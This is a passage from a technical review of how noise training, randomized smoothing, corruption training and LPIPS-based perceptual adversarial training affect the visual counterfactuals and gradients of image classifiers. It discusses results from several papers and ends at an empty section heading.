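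Training near radius 1 could also cause problems, because Augustin and colleagues saw features of the target class appear from roughly that distance. A network trained at radius 1 must keep the original label on some pictures that already contain features of another class, which could blur what it learns about both. This would fit the artefacts that Boreiko and colleagues saw, though they didn't test the explanation.

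For ImageNet, Boreiko and colleagues tried only an l2 radius of 3. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same average shift per value gives an l2 length 7 times as large. Scaled this way, the CIFAR-10 range becomes roughly 1.75 to 5.25, and 3 is well inside it. This is an extrapolation, and classes may not be 7 times as far apart just because the pictures are larger.

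The choice of norm matters more than the radius within that range. An l-infinity-trained network is a poor final choice for l2 or l1.5 counterfactuals, but it is an acceptable starting point. On ImageNet, one epoch of multiple-norm fine-tuning made it match the l2 network, but lowered its clean accuracy by about 5 points.

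## What do classifiers trained on noise or common corruptions show?

The robust networks in the last two ablations were all trained on the worst change an attack could find for each image. Training on noise or common corruptions skips this search, so it takes much less compute. If it also made perturbations look like the target class, the search would be unnecessary. In the seven-network comparison, neither RST-s, trained on noise, nor HenC, trained for corruptions, gave good counterfactuals, but other work suggests that noise-trained classifiers can.

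### Average-case and worst-case training

Noise training replaces the inner maximum of adversarial training with an average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Gaussian noise shifts each colour value independently by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier, let w again hold the weights of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values in the gap between the right class's score and a wrong one's. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √3072, or about 13.9. But the effects of the 3,072 shifts on the gap mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.25 times the length of w. An attack of length 0.5 that points straight against w is about 28 times shorter than the noise, but it lowers the gap by 0.5 times the length of w,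 which is twice that standard deviation.

Suppose the gap for some image is 0.4 times the length of w. The classifier labels about 94.5% of noisy copies correctly, so its average loss is low, but the chosen change always makes it misclassify the image.

For a linear classifier, though, both kinds of training push in the same direction. With a squared loss, the average over the noise works out exactly:

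$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2 = (y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

Noise training therefore penalises the length of w. So does l2 adversarial training, because the worst l2 change of size ε moves the output by ε‖w‖. Since the most effective l2 perturbation of a linear classifier is always a multiple of w, the two methods should give similar-looking perturbations. If noise-trained networks behave differently in practice, it must be because a neural network's gradient varies with the input, so good behaviour under random changes is weaker evidence of good behaviour under the worst one.

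### How far noise errors predict adversarial examples

In Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, the linear picture becomes a prediction. If a linear classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, its nearest error lies at the l2 distance

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a share μ of the standard normal distribution lies. The dimension doesn't appear in the formula, but it does determine how long the noise is. The table gives distances for CIFAR-10 pictures:

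| Noise σ | Typical length of the noise | Nearest error if 10% of copies fail | if 1% fail | if 0.1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.55 |

Ford and colleagues then tested real networks trained normally, with noise, or, on CIFAR-10, adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect for classifiers that still make mistakes in noise.

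The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a theorem that holds for classifiers of any design. For a given error rate under noise, the errors are as far as possible from a typical noisy image when they fill one side of a flat boundary, as they do for a linear classifier. Any errors under noise therefore guarantee that adversarial examples lie close to typical noisy copies of an image, though not to the original image.

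RST-s never trained on an attack, but its training noise makes its 71.4% robust accuracy less surprising. That noise had σ = 0.25, and a linear classifier that misclassified 1% of an input's noisy copies at that level would have its nearest error at a distance of 0.58, just outside the test radius of 0.5.

The formula's predictions are less accurate than a plot of medians suggests. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of copies with noise of σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image classified as a poodle is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. A second attack, which could target any wrong class, found an image classified as "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The adversarially trained network deviated from the formula more than the others did, and its errors were farther away than predicted.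 Ford and colleagues also describe a network for handwritten digits that adversarial training made robust to small attacks but no better in noise. So adversarial training can add robustness that noise tests miss, and that extra robustness may be what shows in the perturbations.

### Two ways to train on noise

A simple way to train a classifier on noise is Gaussian augmentation, which adds Gaussian noise to the training images and keeps their labels. Ford and colleagues drew a new standard deviation σ for each image, between 0 and an upper limit such as 0.4. Networks trained this way can still misclassify noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network they trained at σ = 0.15 got 99.9% of its noisy training images right but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

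RST-s uses stability training, in the version of Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. The network is scored on the clean image as usual, and a second term penalises it if noise changes its answer:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

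D_KL measures how far the probabilities on the noisy copy x′ differ from those on the clean picture, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If a two-class network outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean picture and 0.6 and 0.4 on the noisy one, the penalty is 0.23β. If it outputs 0.9 and 0.1 on both, the penalty is zero, even if the prediction is wrong.

The second term needs no correct label, so the method can use unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select the 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images that were most similar to the CIFAR-10 classes, then labelled them with an ordinary network's predictions. They used noise with σ = 0.25, which visibly degrades a 32 × 32 image, so the network has to rely on features that survive it. One would expect this to favour shapes over fine texture.

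### Randomized smoothing

Carmon and colleagues didn't intend anyone to use their network by itself. At test time they classify many noisy copies of the picture and return the most common answer, a procedure called randomized smoothing. Its appeal is a guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved in its tightest form. If the network gives the top class on a share p_A of noisy copies, and no other class on more than a share p_B, then no l2 change shorter than

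$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, R is 0.58. With 80% and 20% it is 0.21. With two classes this is the formula of Ford and colleagues seen from the other side, since the network that comes closest to breaking the guarantee is a linear one.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct predictions for 49% of test images against changes of length up to 0.5, using noise with σ = 0.25. Clean accuracy was 67%. For changes of length up to 3, they needed σ = 1, and the guarantee covered only 12% of images while clean accuracy fell to 44%. The guaranteed accuracies are lower limits on robust accuracy, whereas accuracies measured with attacks are upper limits.

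Smoothing does not change a linear classifier, as Cohen and colleagues show, but it considerably changes a neural network and also changes its gradient. The smoothed network's gradient is the average of the original network's gradients at noisy copies of the input. Components that point in different directions at different copies cancel out, leaving those that all the copies share.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the image-generation experiments of Santurkar and colleagues on an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian augmentation and smoothed with σ = 0.5. At each step they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image, and they let the image move up to an l2 distance of 40. The starting image became grainy with a plain network, but with the smoothed network it gained coherent features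 of the target class, as it did with an adversarially trained network. The smoothed network could also generate images of a class from a random start, though these often lacked overall coherence. A "solar dish", for example, came out as several overlapping dishes.

With noise level σ = 1, the search tended to produce a single instance of the target class, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered features across the image. Kaur and colleagues chose the starting images and targets at random, which guards against cherry-picking, but their evidence consists of pictures they judged by eye. They present the finding as support for the idea that readable gradients come with robustness in general, not only with adversarial training.

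### Why did RST-s change so little?

Both networks trained on noise, yet one gave class-like pictures and the other gave almost unchanged ones. The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Kaur and colleagues | Boreiko and colleagues, RST-s |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Noise σ | 0.5 in the main experiment | 0.25 in training |
| Generation budget (l2) | 40 | 2.5 |
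| The budget as an equal shift of every value | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Gradient | average over 20 noisy copies | probably of the single picture |
| What the search raises | the target's raw score | the target's log-probability |

Too little noise probably doesn't explain the RST-s result. Kaur and colleagues found scattered features at low σ, but the effect of a given σ depends on picture size. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise before their content disappears. Shrinking a picture from 224 pixels wide to 32 averages each block of 49 pixels into one and cuts the noise by a factor of 7, so σ = 0.5 on ImageNet is like 0.07 on CIFAR-10. By that measure, RST-s was trained on much stronger noise than the network that gave the good pictures.

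The size of the change can account for part of the difference, since Kaur and colleagues' budget is more than twice as large per colour value. But RATIO and GU+FT added visible features of the target class within the same budget of 2.5, so a small budget doesn't explain why RST-s did worse than those two.

Smoothing is a better candidate. The RST-s network in the seven-way comparison has 87.9% clean accuracy, whereas Carmon and colleagues report 80.7% for their smoothed classifier. The gap suggests that Boreiko and colleagues tested the network without smoothing, and so followed the gradient at a single point instead of an average over noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier work in which this kind of averaging made a classifier's gradients much easier to interpret. Averaging over 20 copies shrinks the parts of the gradient that vary independently between copies by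 a factor of about 4.5.

Smoothing also sets a minimum size for perturbations that reach the target class with high confidence. A result that Cohen and colleagues cite implies that raising a smoothed probability from 1% to 99% takes an l2 change of at least 4.65σ. At σ = 0.25 that is 1.16, nearly half of the CIFAR-10 budget. An unsmoothed network has no such minimum. RST-s may withstand changes of 0.5 on most images, yet a slightly larger change that no one would notice may still completely change its output.

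The objective may matter as well. Kaur and colleagues found that images looked better when the search raised the target class's raw score than when it raised the smoothed network's probability. Log-probability has a maximum of zero, and raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 improves it by only 0.009, so a search that reaches a high probability early gains little by adding more of the target class. A raw score can keep rising until the search uses up its perturbation budget.

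Testing this would require no training, because RST-s already exists. It would take eight batches of counterfactuals, generated with and without averaging, at radii of 2.5 and about 5.7 (the CIFAR-10 equivalent of 40), and with both objectives. Until someone runs this test, the poor results of RST-s are evidence about the unsmoothed network and shouldn't count against noise training with smoothing.

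### Guiding a diffusion model

Diffusion models offer a larger test of noise-trained classifiers. Adding the gradient of a classifier's log-probability, ∇ log p(y | xₜ, t), at each denoising step can steer a diffusion model towards a class y, where xₜ is the partly denoised image and t indicates how much noise it still contains. A classifier trained only on clean photographs would work poorly on these images, so guidance classifiers are usually trained on images at every noise level.

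Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, added an attack to this training. They first mix an image with noise, then run PGD within an l2 radius of 0.5 for at most 7 steps, and stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer. Without the early stop, a full attack on an already noisy picture can overwhelm the classifier early in training. They kept the architecture of the existing noise-trained classifier and compared the two on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels:

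| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| noise-trained and adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. Adversarial training made the images more faithful and less varied. The noise-trained classifier had already improved the FID by 2.94, and adversarial training improved it by a further 0.12. Part of the 2.94 gain may be only an adversarial shift in the features that FID uses, as with BIGRoC's ordinary classifier.

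People also preferred the robust classifier's images, by a modest margin. Kawar and colleagues showed evaluators 200 pairs of images, each pair made with the same class and random seed, and asked which image was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the noise-trained one. The survey is a better test of image quality than of class specificity, because the diffusion model already received the class label as an input and neither classifier had to supply the class by itself.

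On CIFAR-10 the effect nearly vanishes. The FID is 7.67 without guidance, 7.62 with the best setting of the noise-trained classifier, and 7.58 with the best setting of the robust one. Kawar and colleagues also tried five training threat models (l2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and l-infinity radii of 4/255 and 8/255), with three attack lengths each. All fifteen scores lie between 7.60 and 7.67, which is too close to rank the threat models.

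Their theoretical case for the robust classifier is weaker than it looks. They prove that adding any function g(x) to all of a classifier's raw scores changes the gradients of those scores arbitrarily without changing the classifier's loss or accuracy. But guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, which stays the same because the added function cancels out. The proof does apply to methods that follow a raw score, such as the search of Kaur and colleagues. A milder argument still holds for guidance, which is that ordinary training checks a classifier's answers at the images it samples but does not directly control the slope between them.

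The most useful evidence on the RST-s puzzle comes from a side experiment by Kawar and colleagues, who altered ordinary photographs towards target classes using 7 steps of PGD and an l2 budget of 100. The robust classifier's images fitted the target better, and the noise-trained classifier's images contained more adversarial noise. So even a very large budget did not let a noise-trained network match the robust one without gradient averaging. The test is not clean, however, because the classifiers were set to expect noise-free images, and for that setting the noise-trained one had learned from nearly clean images, much like an ordinary network.

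Training on noise can also produce a network that improves images without a classifier. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* compares its adversarially trained classifier with a network trained to predict the noise in a noisy image. On CIFAR-10, the noise predictor lowered the generator's FID from 4.34 to 3.37, and the classifier lowered it to 3.47. That classifier separates two kinds of unfinished image rather than image classes, so the result is evidence only about realism.

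### Training for common corruptions

ImageNet-C is the standard test of resistance to ordinary damage. It applies 15 corruptions, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10 has a counterpart. Ford and colleagues used both to see whether noise training and adversarial training carry over. For an ImageNet network that they trained with Gaussian augmentation, accuracy averaged over the five levels was:

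| Corruption | Plain network | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| all that they could run | 45.0% | 52.6% |

On CIFAR-10, training on noise worked better overall than adversarial training, but adversarial training did better on every kind of blur. Both methods reduced accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network had 55.3% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the normally trained network.

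The gains from noise training can also be brittle. When Ford and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, which are compressed after the corruption, the gain on Gaussian noise shrank from 27 points to less than 4. At the highest noise level, compression cut the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%, though a person can hardly see the difference. The network had learned to handle one kind of noise but failed on slightly different noise, even though the change was not chosen to cause errors.

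Other methods target corruptions directly. AugMix, the method behind HenC, applies several random chains of simple operations such as rotation, shearing and reducing the number of colour levels, blends the results with the original picture, and penalises the network when its predictions on the blended versions differ from its prediction on the original. The penalty resembles that of stability training, with image operations in place of noise. Adversarial Noise Training falls between average-case and worst-case training. A small second network learns which distribution of noise harms the classifier most, and the classifier trains on samples from it. The second network can't tailor the noise to one picture, so most of the noise's effect during training still cancels, as in the linear example.

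HenC does well on corrupted pictures but has almost no l2 robustness. This doesn't contradict Ford and colleagues, as the table of distances shows. A linear classifier that fails on 10% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 has its nearest error at an l2 distance of 0.13, and one that fails on only 0.1% has its nearest error at 0.31. A classifier can therefore do well under moderate noise and still have no robustness at 0.5.

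Blur and fog constrain the classifier even less. Fifteen corruptions at five levels give 75 altered versions of a picture, which cover at most 75 of its 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the classifier reacts strongly to a fine-grained pattern that photographs don't contain. Blurring or fogging a photograph doesn't add that pattern, so training on the altered pictures doesn't push the network to lose that sensitivity. An attack or a search for a counterfactual adds the pattern, which sharply raises the target class's probability but looks like noise to a person. Adversarial training would have found the same pattern and trained the network not to react to it.

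### Separating safe corruptions from changes of class

An l2 or l-infinity ball treats all changes of one size alike, although heavy blur leaves a frog a frog and a change of the same size could turn it into a cat. Projected Displacement, a threat model proposed by Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measures a change by its direction as well. They call a direction u unsafe for a picture x if moving far enough along it changes the true class. The threat of a change δ is

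$$d(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\ \text{unsafe}}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of the part of δ that points along u, and g(x, u) is the distance one can travel along u before the class changes. A threat of 1 means that the change goes as far towards another class as the boundary. Nobody knows the true boundaries, so in practice the unsafe directions run from the picture to training images of other classes.

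The linear example carries over to CIFAR-10, where noise of σ = 0.25 has a length of about 13.9. If the boundary lies at a distance of 4 along some unsafe direction, the noise typically moves about 0.25 along that direction, for a threat of 0.06. A change of the same length pointed straight at the other class has a threat of about 3.5. Across the directions to all 45,000 training images of other classes, the largest chance overlap with the noise would be around four standard deviations, for a threat of about 0.26.

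Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate their threat measure with a photograph of a rose hip. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation, all with an l-infinity size of 240/255, leave it a rose hip, and the measure rates them as low threats. A fourth change of the same size turns the image into another class and is rated a high threat. They report that on ImageNet the measure separates class-preserving from class-changing perturbations about as well as DreamSim, a perceptual distance fitted to human judgements, and it needs no pretrained network. The set of changes below a given threat is convex, so existing attacks can search it, and Muthukumar and colleagues adapted the AutoAttack suite to do so.

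A classifier that was robust in this sense would have to ignore blur, noise and the small adversarial grain, which points towards no other class in particular, but could still change its answer along directions that lead to another class. This is close to a description of a classifier with readable perturbations. The method's weakness is that it finds the unsafe directions by comparing pictures pixel by pixel. If cheetah spots were painted on a cougar a few pixels away from where any training cheetah has them, the change might overlap with none of the stored directions. It would then count as safe even though the animal would look like a cheetah.

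## What do classifiers trained against perceptual attacks show?

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares pictures by a neural network's internal activations. Its appeal is that when a pattern moves by a few pixels, the network's deeper layers change less than the pixels do, because each of their units covers a whole region of the picture. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained classifiers to withstand any change within a given LPIPS distance. PAT, the network of this kind in the seven-way comparison, produced counterfactuals with strong artefacts, although such a classifier would be expected to change its answer only when the picture looks different to people, and so to give good counterfactuals.

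### LPIPS and the neural perceptual threat model

At each position in each layer, a network has a list of activations, one per channel. LPIPS scales this list to length 1, divides the result by the square root of the layer's width times its height, and joins all the lists into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

In a layer with one position and two channels, one picture might give activations of (3, 4) and another (4, 3). Scaling each to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. A picture with activations of (6, 8) would be at distance 0 from the first, because only the pattern across channels counts.

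The original LPIPS also weights each channel to fit people's judgements of which of two altered pictures is closer to a reference. Laidlaw and colleagues omit the weights because the distance tracks human judgements well without them.

Laidlaw and colleagues define the neural perceptual threat model as the set of all images within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. This set is a computable substitute for the set of images that people cannot tell apart from the original. The activations used to compute LPIPS can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the classifier under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues call the attack externally bounded if it uses a separate network and self-bounded if it uses the classifier itself.

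### How the perceptual attacks work

An LPIPS ball has no simple shape, so even a single attack step is hard to compute. Perceptual PGD approximates the change in φ as Jδ, where δ is a small change to the picture and J is the matrix of φ's derivatives. If g is the gradient of the attack's loss, the best step of a given LPIPS length is proportional to

$$\delta^* \propto (J^\top J)^{-1} g$$

Suppose g is equally large along two directions, but φ changes ten times less along one of them. The step then goes 100 times further in that direction. The attack mostly uses changes that barely affect the distance network's output. The rest of the attack works like ordinary PGD.

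The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\; d(x,\tilde x)-\epsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with the distance outside it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by 10 whenever the search ends outside the ball, for up to five searches. If the result is still outside the ball, LPA projects it back in.

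### Perceptual Adversarial Training

Perceptual Adversarial Training, the source of the name PAT, uses the objective of Mądry and colleagues with an LPIPS ball as the set of allowed changes. Each training step works as follows:

1. Select the images in the batch that the network already labels correctly.
2. Attack each of them with Fast-LPA, a single 10-step search in which λ rises from 1 to 10 and the step length shrinks.
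3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. In the self-bounded variant, use the adjusted network to measure distances for the next batch.

Attacking only images that the classifier already labelled correctly raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.5% to 82.4% but reduced robustness. Fast-LPA skips the final projection, so some training images lie outside the ball of radius 0.5. When Laidlaw and colleagues restored the projection, accuracy against the worst of four other attack types fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. The nominal radius therefore understates how strong the training was.

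The main appeal of PAT is its robustness to attacks not used in training. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly, the recolouring attack remaps colours, and the last column counts only images that the network classifies correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
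|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT, bounded by AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Training on the worst of the four attacks reached 21.4% in the last column and took about four times as long as PAT. On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, self-bounded PAT had 32.5% accuracy against five attack types together, compared with 12.3% for l2 training. PAT was also slightly more robust to common corruptions overall than l2 or l-infinity training.

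PAT defends against a range of attacks, but it is weaker than l2 training against l2 attacks. It also remains vulnerable to perceptual attacks. On CIFAR-10, LPA with an AlexNet distance of at most 0.5 cut the self-bounded network's accuracy to 2.1% and the AlexNet-bounded network's to 9.8%. A search for counterfactuals can exploit the same kind of weakness.

### How visible the changes are

To check whether LPIPS matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers pairs of ImageNet-100 pictures, an original and an attacked copy. Each picture appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and the workers judged whether the two were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on seven attack types, each at three strengths. When the two pictures were identical, workers called them different 4.1% of the time.

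The share of changes that people noticed correlated strongly with LPIPS distance (r = 0.94 with AlexNet's activations). The correlation was weaker for l2 distance, even compared with LPIPS computed from an untrained network. But these correlations use averages for whole attack settings, and attacks with the same LPIPS bound can differ greatly in how often people notice their changes. At an AlexNet bound of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes made by Perceptual PGD and 27% of those made by LPA.

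The workers only judged whether two pictures differed. Their answers are evidence that LPIPS is a reasonable measure of visibility, but they don't show whether a visible change is a recognisable feature, such as a cheetah's spots, or just a smear of colour.

### Why PAT's counterfactuals may have artefacts

Boreiko and colleagues tested the self-bounded CIFAR-10 network but did not explain its artefacts. Several explanations are possible, and nobody has tested any of them directly.

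Low l2 robustness alone can't explain PAT's artefacts. PAT is much less l2-robust than the three networks with the best counterfactuals, but the l1-trained network in the ablation with seven small networks had nearly the same l2 robust accuracy as PAT (64.9% against 62.4%) and gave the best-looking pictures of the seven.

The same ablation suggests a different cause, training that is too strong. PAT's clean accuracy of 82.4% is close to that of the two small networks whose pictures showed artefacts, the one trained at l2 radius 1 (80.6%) and the l-infinity network (82.8%). The networks with good pictures had between 84.8% and 90.8%. PAT may therefore share the problem suggested earlier for l2 radius 1, where the training changes are large enough to add features of another class. This is conjecture from a handful of networks, and PAT has a different architecture from the others. If it is right,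 the AlexNet-bounded network, which has only 71.6% clean accuracy, should have worse artefacts.

Another explanation is that the distance itself is at fault, since LPIPS comes from a neural network and inherits its weaknesses. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, moved a picture towards an unrelated one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original within that of a slightly noisy copy. The resulting pictures were on average 16 times as far from the originals in l2 as the noisy copies were, and looked very different from the originals. They also searched for the small l2 change that most increased the LPIPS distance. The changed pictures looked almost the same as the originals, but the LPIPS distance between them was about three times the average between different photographs. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) likewise found that imperceptible changes often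 reverse which of two pictures a metric rates as closer to a reference.

If the LPIPS ball contains pictures that look like another class, training penalises the classifier for recognising that class. If the ball leaves out some nearly invisible changes, the classifier may not learn to ignore them, and a later search can use them to raise the target class's probability.

Kettunen and colleagues also measured how unevenly LPIPS responds to small changes. For the squared distance, the ratio between the most and least sensitive directions averaged about 112 million on small test images. The relative lengths of an LPIPS ball depend on the square root of this ratio, so near a photograph the ball is roughly 10,000 times as long in one direction as in another, whereas an l2 ball is equally long in every direction. Their E-LPIPS, which averages the distance over random shifts, flips, colour changes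 and rescalings of both images, had a ratio of about 26,000 and was much harder to attack.

These tests used ordinary networks, whereas the self-bounded PAT network measures distance with its own activations, which become more robust during training and so should be harder to fool. But if a tiny change to the pixels makes those activations jump, the change lies outside the ball and the training attack cannot use it. Training therefore doesn't penalise fragility in such directions, and the network could in principle remain fragile there. Its 62.4% robust accuracy means that it isn't fragile everywhere, but no one has checked whether the artefacts lie in these directions.

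Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, offer the closest evidence that the choice of distance matters to PAT. They keep AlexNet's activations but refit the channel weights on attacked pictures, which makes the distance harder to fool. They then repeated the perceptual attacks on the two CIFAR-10 PAT networks with R-LPIPS as the limit:

| Network | Perceptual PGD, LPIPS limit | Perceptual PGD, R-LPIPS limit | LPA, LPIPS limit | LPA, R-LPIPS limit |
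|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, self-bounded | 13.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PAT, bounded by AlexNet | 26.6% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 0.2% |

The drop suggests that PAT networks are vulnerable to changes that LPIPS would have ruled out. But both limits are 0.5, and R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS to the same slight change, so an R-LPIPS ball of that size may allow bigger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the changes as invisible based on example pictures. They also count l-infinity changes of 0.05, about 13/255, as nearly imperceptible, although the workers in the earlier study noticed 39% of changes of 8/255.

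The artefacts could also come from the mismatch between PAT's training threat model and the l2 generation budget. A mismatch isn't always harmful. It hurt the l2-trained GU network under an l1 budget, but the l1-trained network gave good pictures under an l2 budget. PAT's case may be worse because the LPIPS ball is uneven, and where it is narrowest, an l2 change of 2.5 would go far beyond the perturbations used in training. One could test this by generating PAT's counterfactuals within an LPIPS ball, using LPA with a target class. If the artefacts disappeared, the mismatch would be the likely cause, though an LPIPS budget could introduce its own artefacts, because the search could exploit the distance network.

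PAT was the only perceptually trained network in the comparison, and in tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, small changes to its training procedure considerably changed its accuracy under attack. Lowering the training radius from 0.5 to 0.4 cut accuracy against the four attacks together from 21.9% to 4.9%, while attacking every image instead of only the correctly labelled ones raised it to 26.8%. The artefacts may therefore be specific to this network rather than a result of perceptual training in general.

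### Constraining the change instead of the classifier

A perceptual distance can also limit the change while the classifier stays as it is. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, take an ordinary ImageNet classifier and minimise

$$(M(x')-T)^2+\lambda'\sum_{l}\|C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

M is the score of the original class minus the best score of any other class, and T is a negative target, so a small first term means the classifier now predicts a different class. The middle term penalises changes to C⁽ˡ⁾, the activations of layer l, in the chosen layers. The full objective is close to that of a self-bounded LPA against an ordinary classifier, with an extra penalty on pixel changes.

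One explanation of adversarial examples is that a small change can grow at each layer until it overwhelms the output. The penalty discourages this growth, so the search has to find another way to change the output. In the examples by Elliott and colleagues, the changes then concentrate on the object and leave most of the background unchanged.

Elliott and colleagues turned the size of the change at each pixel into a heat map and tested it on three benchmarks. In the first, a box drawn around the strongest region counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the box was wrong 43% of the time with the penalty and 46% without it. Multiplying the map by the classifier's gradient lowered the error to 41%, compared with 44% for the best rival method. They had used the first 1,000 of these photographs to choose which layers to penalise, which slightly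 favours their method.

In the deletion test, which greys out the highest-ranked pixels first, their map made the classifier's confidence fall faster than any rival map did. Their map tied for third in the reverse test, which restores pixels to a blurred picture. In a pointing game, the map's strongest point fell on the right object 85.1% of the time with the penalty and 81.2% without it, compared with 88.0% for the best rival.

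All three benchmarks measure where the change falls. Elliott and colleagues report that the changes are imperceptible, so the altered picture is as realistic as the original and shows no features of another class. They suggest that the changes stay invisible because the penalty only blocks them from growing through the layers, and many tiny pixel changes can still add up. The search also has no target class, since any class other than the original counts. Their method is therefore good for finding the pixels that a decision depends on, but it doesn't produce visual counterfactuals from an ordinary classifier.

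### Newer perceptual distances

More recent distances are far harder to fool than LPIPS. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, fine-tuned the image half of CLIP against l-infinity changes of 4/255. One of their methods keeps the activations of attacked pictures close to those that the original CLIP gives to the clean ones:

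$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

One test of the distances used NIGHTS, a collection of picture triplets in which people chose which of two pictures is more like a third. An ordinary CLIP network agreed with people on 87.2% of the triplets, but on none under attack. The robust version of CLIP agreed on 90.6%, and on 74.3% under attack. R-LPIPS agreed on 71.6%, and on 16.2% under attack. Making CLIP robust thus improved its match with human judgement even on unaltered pictures.

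Croce and colleagues also started from a noisy grey image and changed it until its activations matched a caption. The ordinary network produced mostly noise, while the robust ones produced recognisable subjects. This is promising for class specificity, but the experiment tests image generation rather than counterfactuals, because the search did not start from a photograph and had no budget to keep it near one.

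*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* measures counterfactuals, but it uses its robust distance to guide changes for ordinary classifiers. No one seems to have published a test of the counterfactuals of a classifier trained against one of these newer distances.

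## Why does worst-case training make gradients look like classes?

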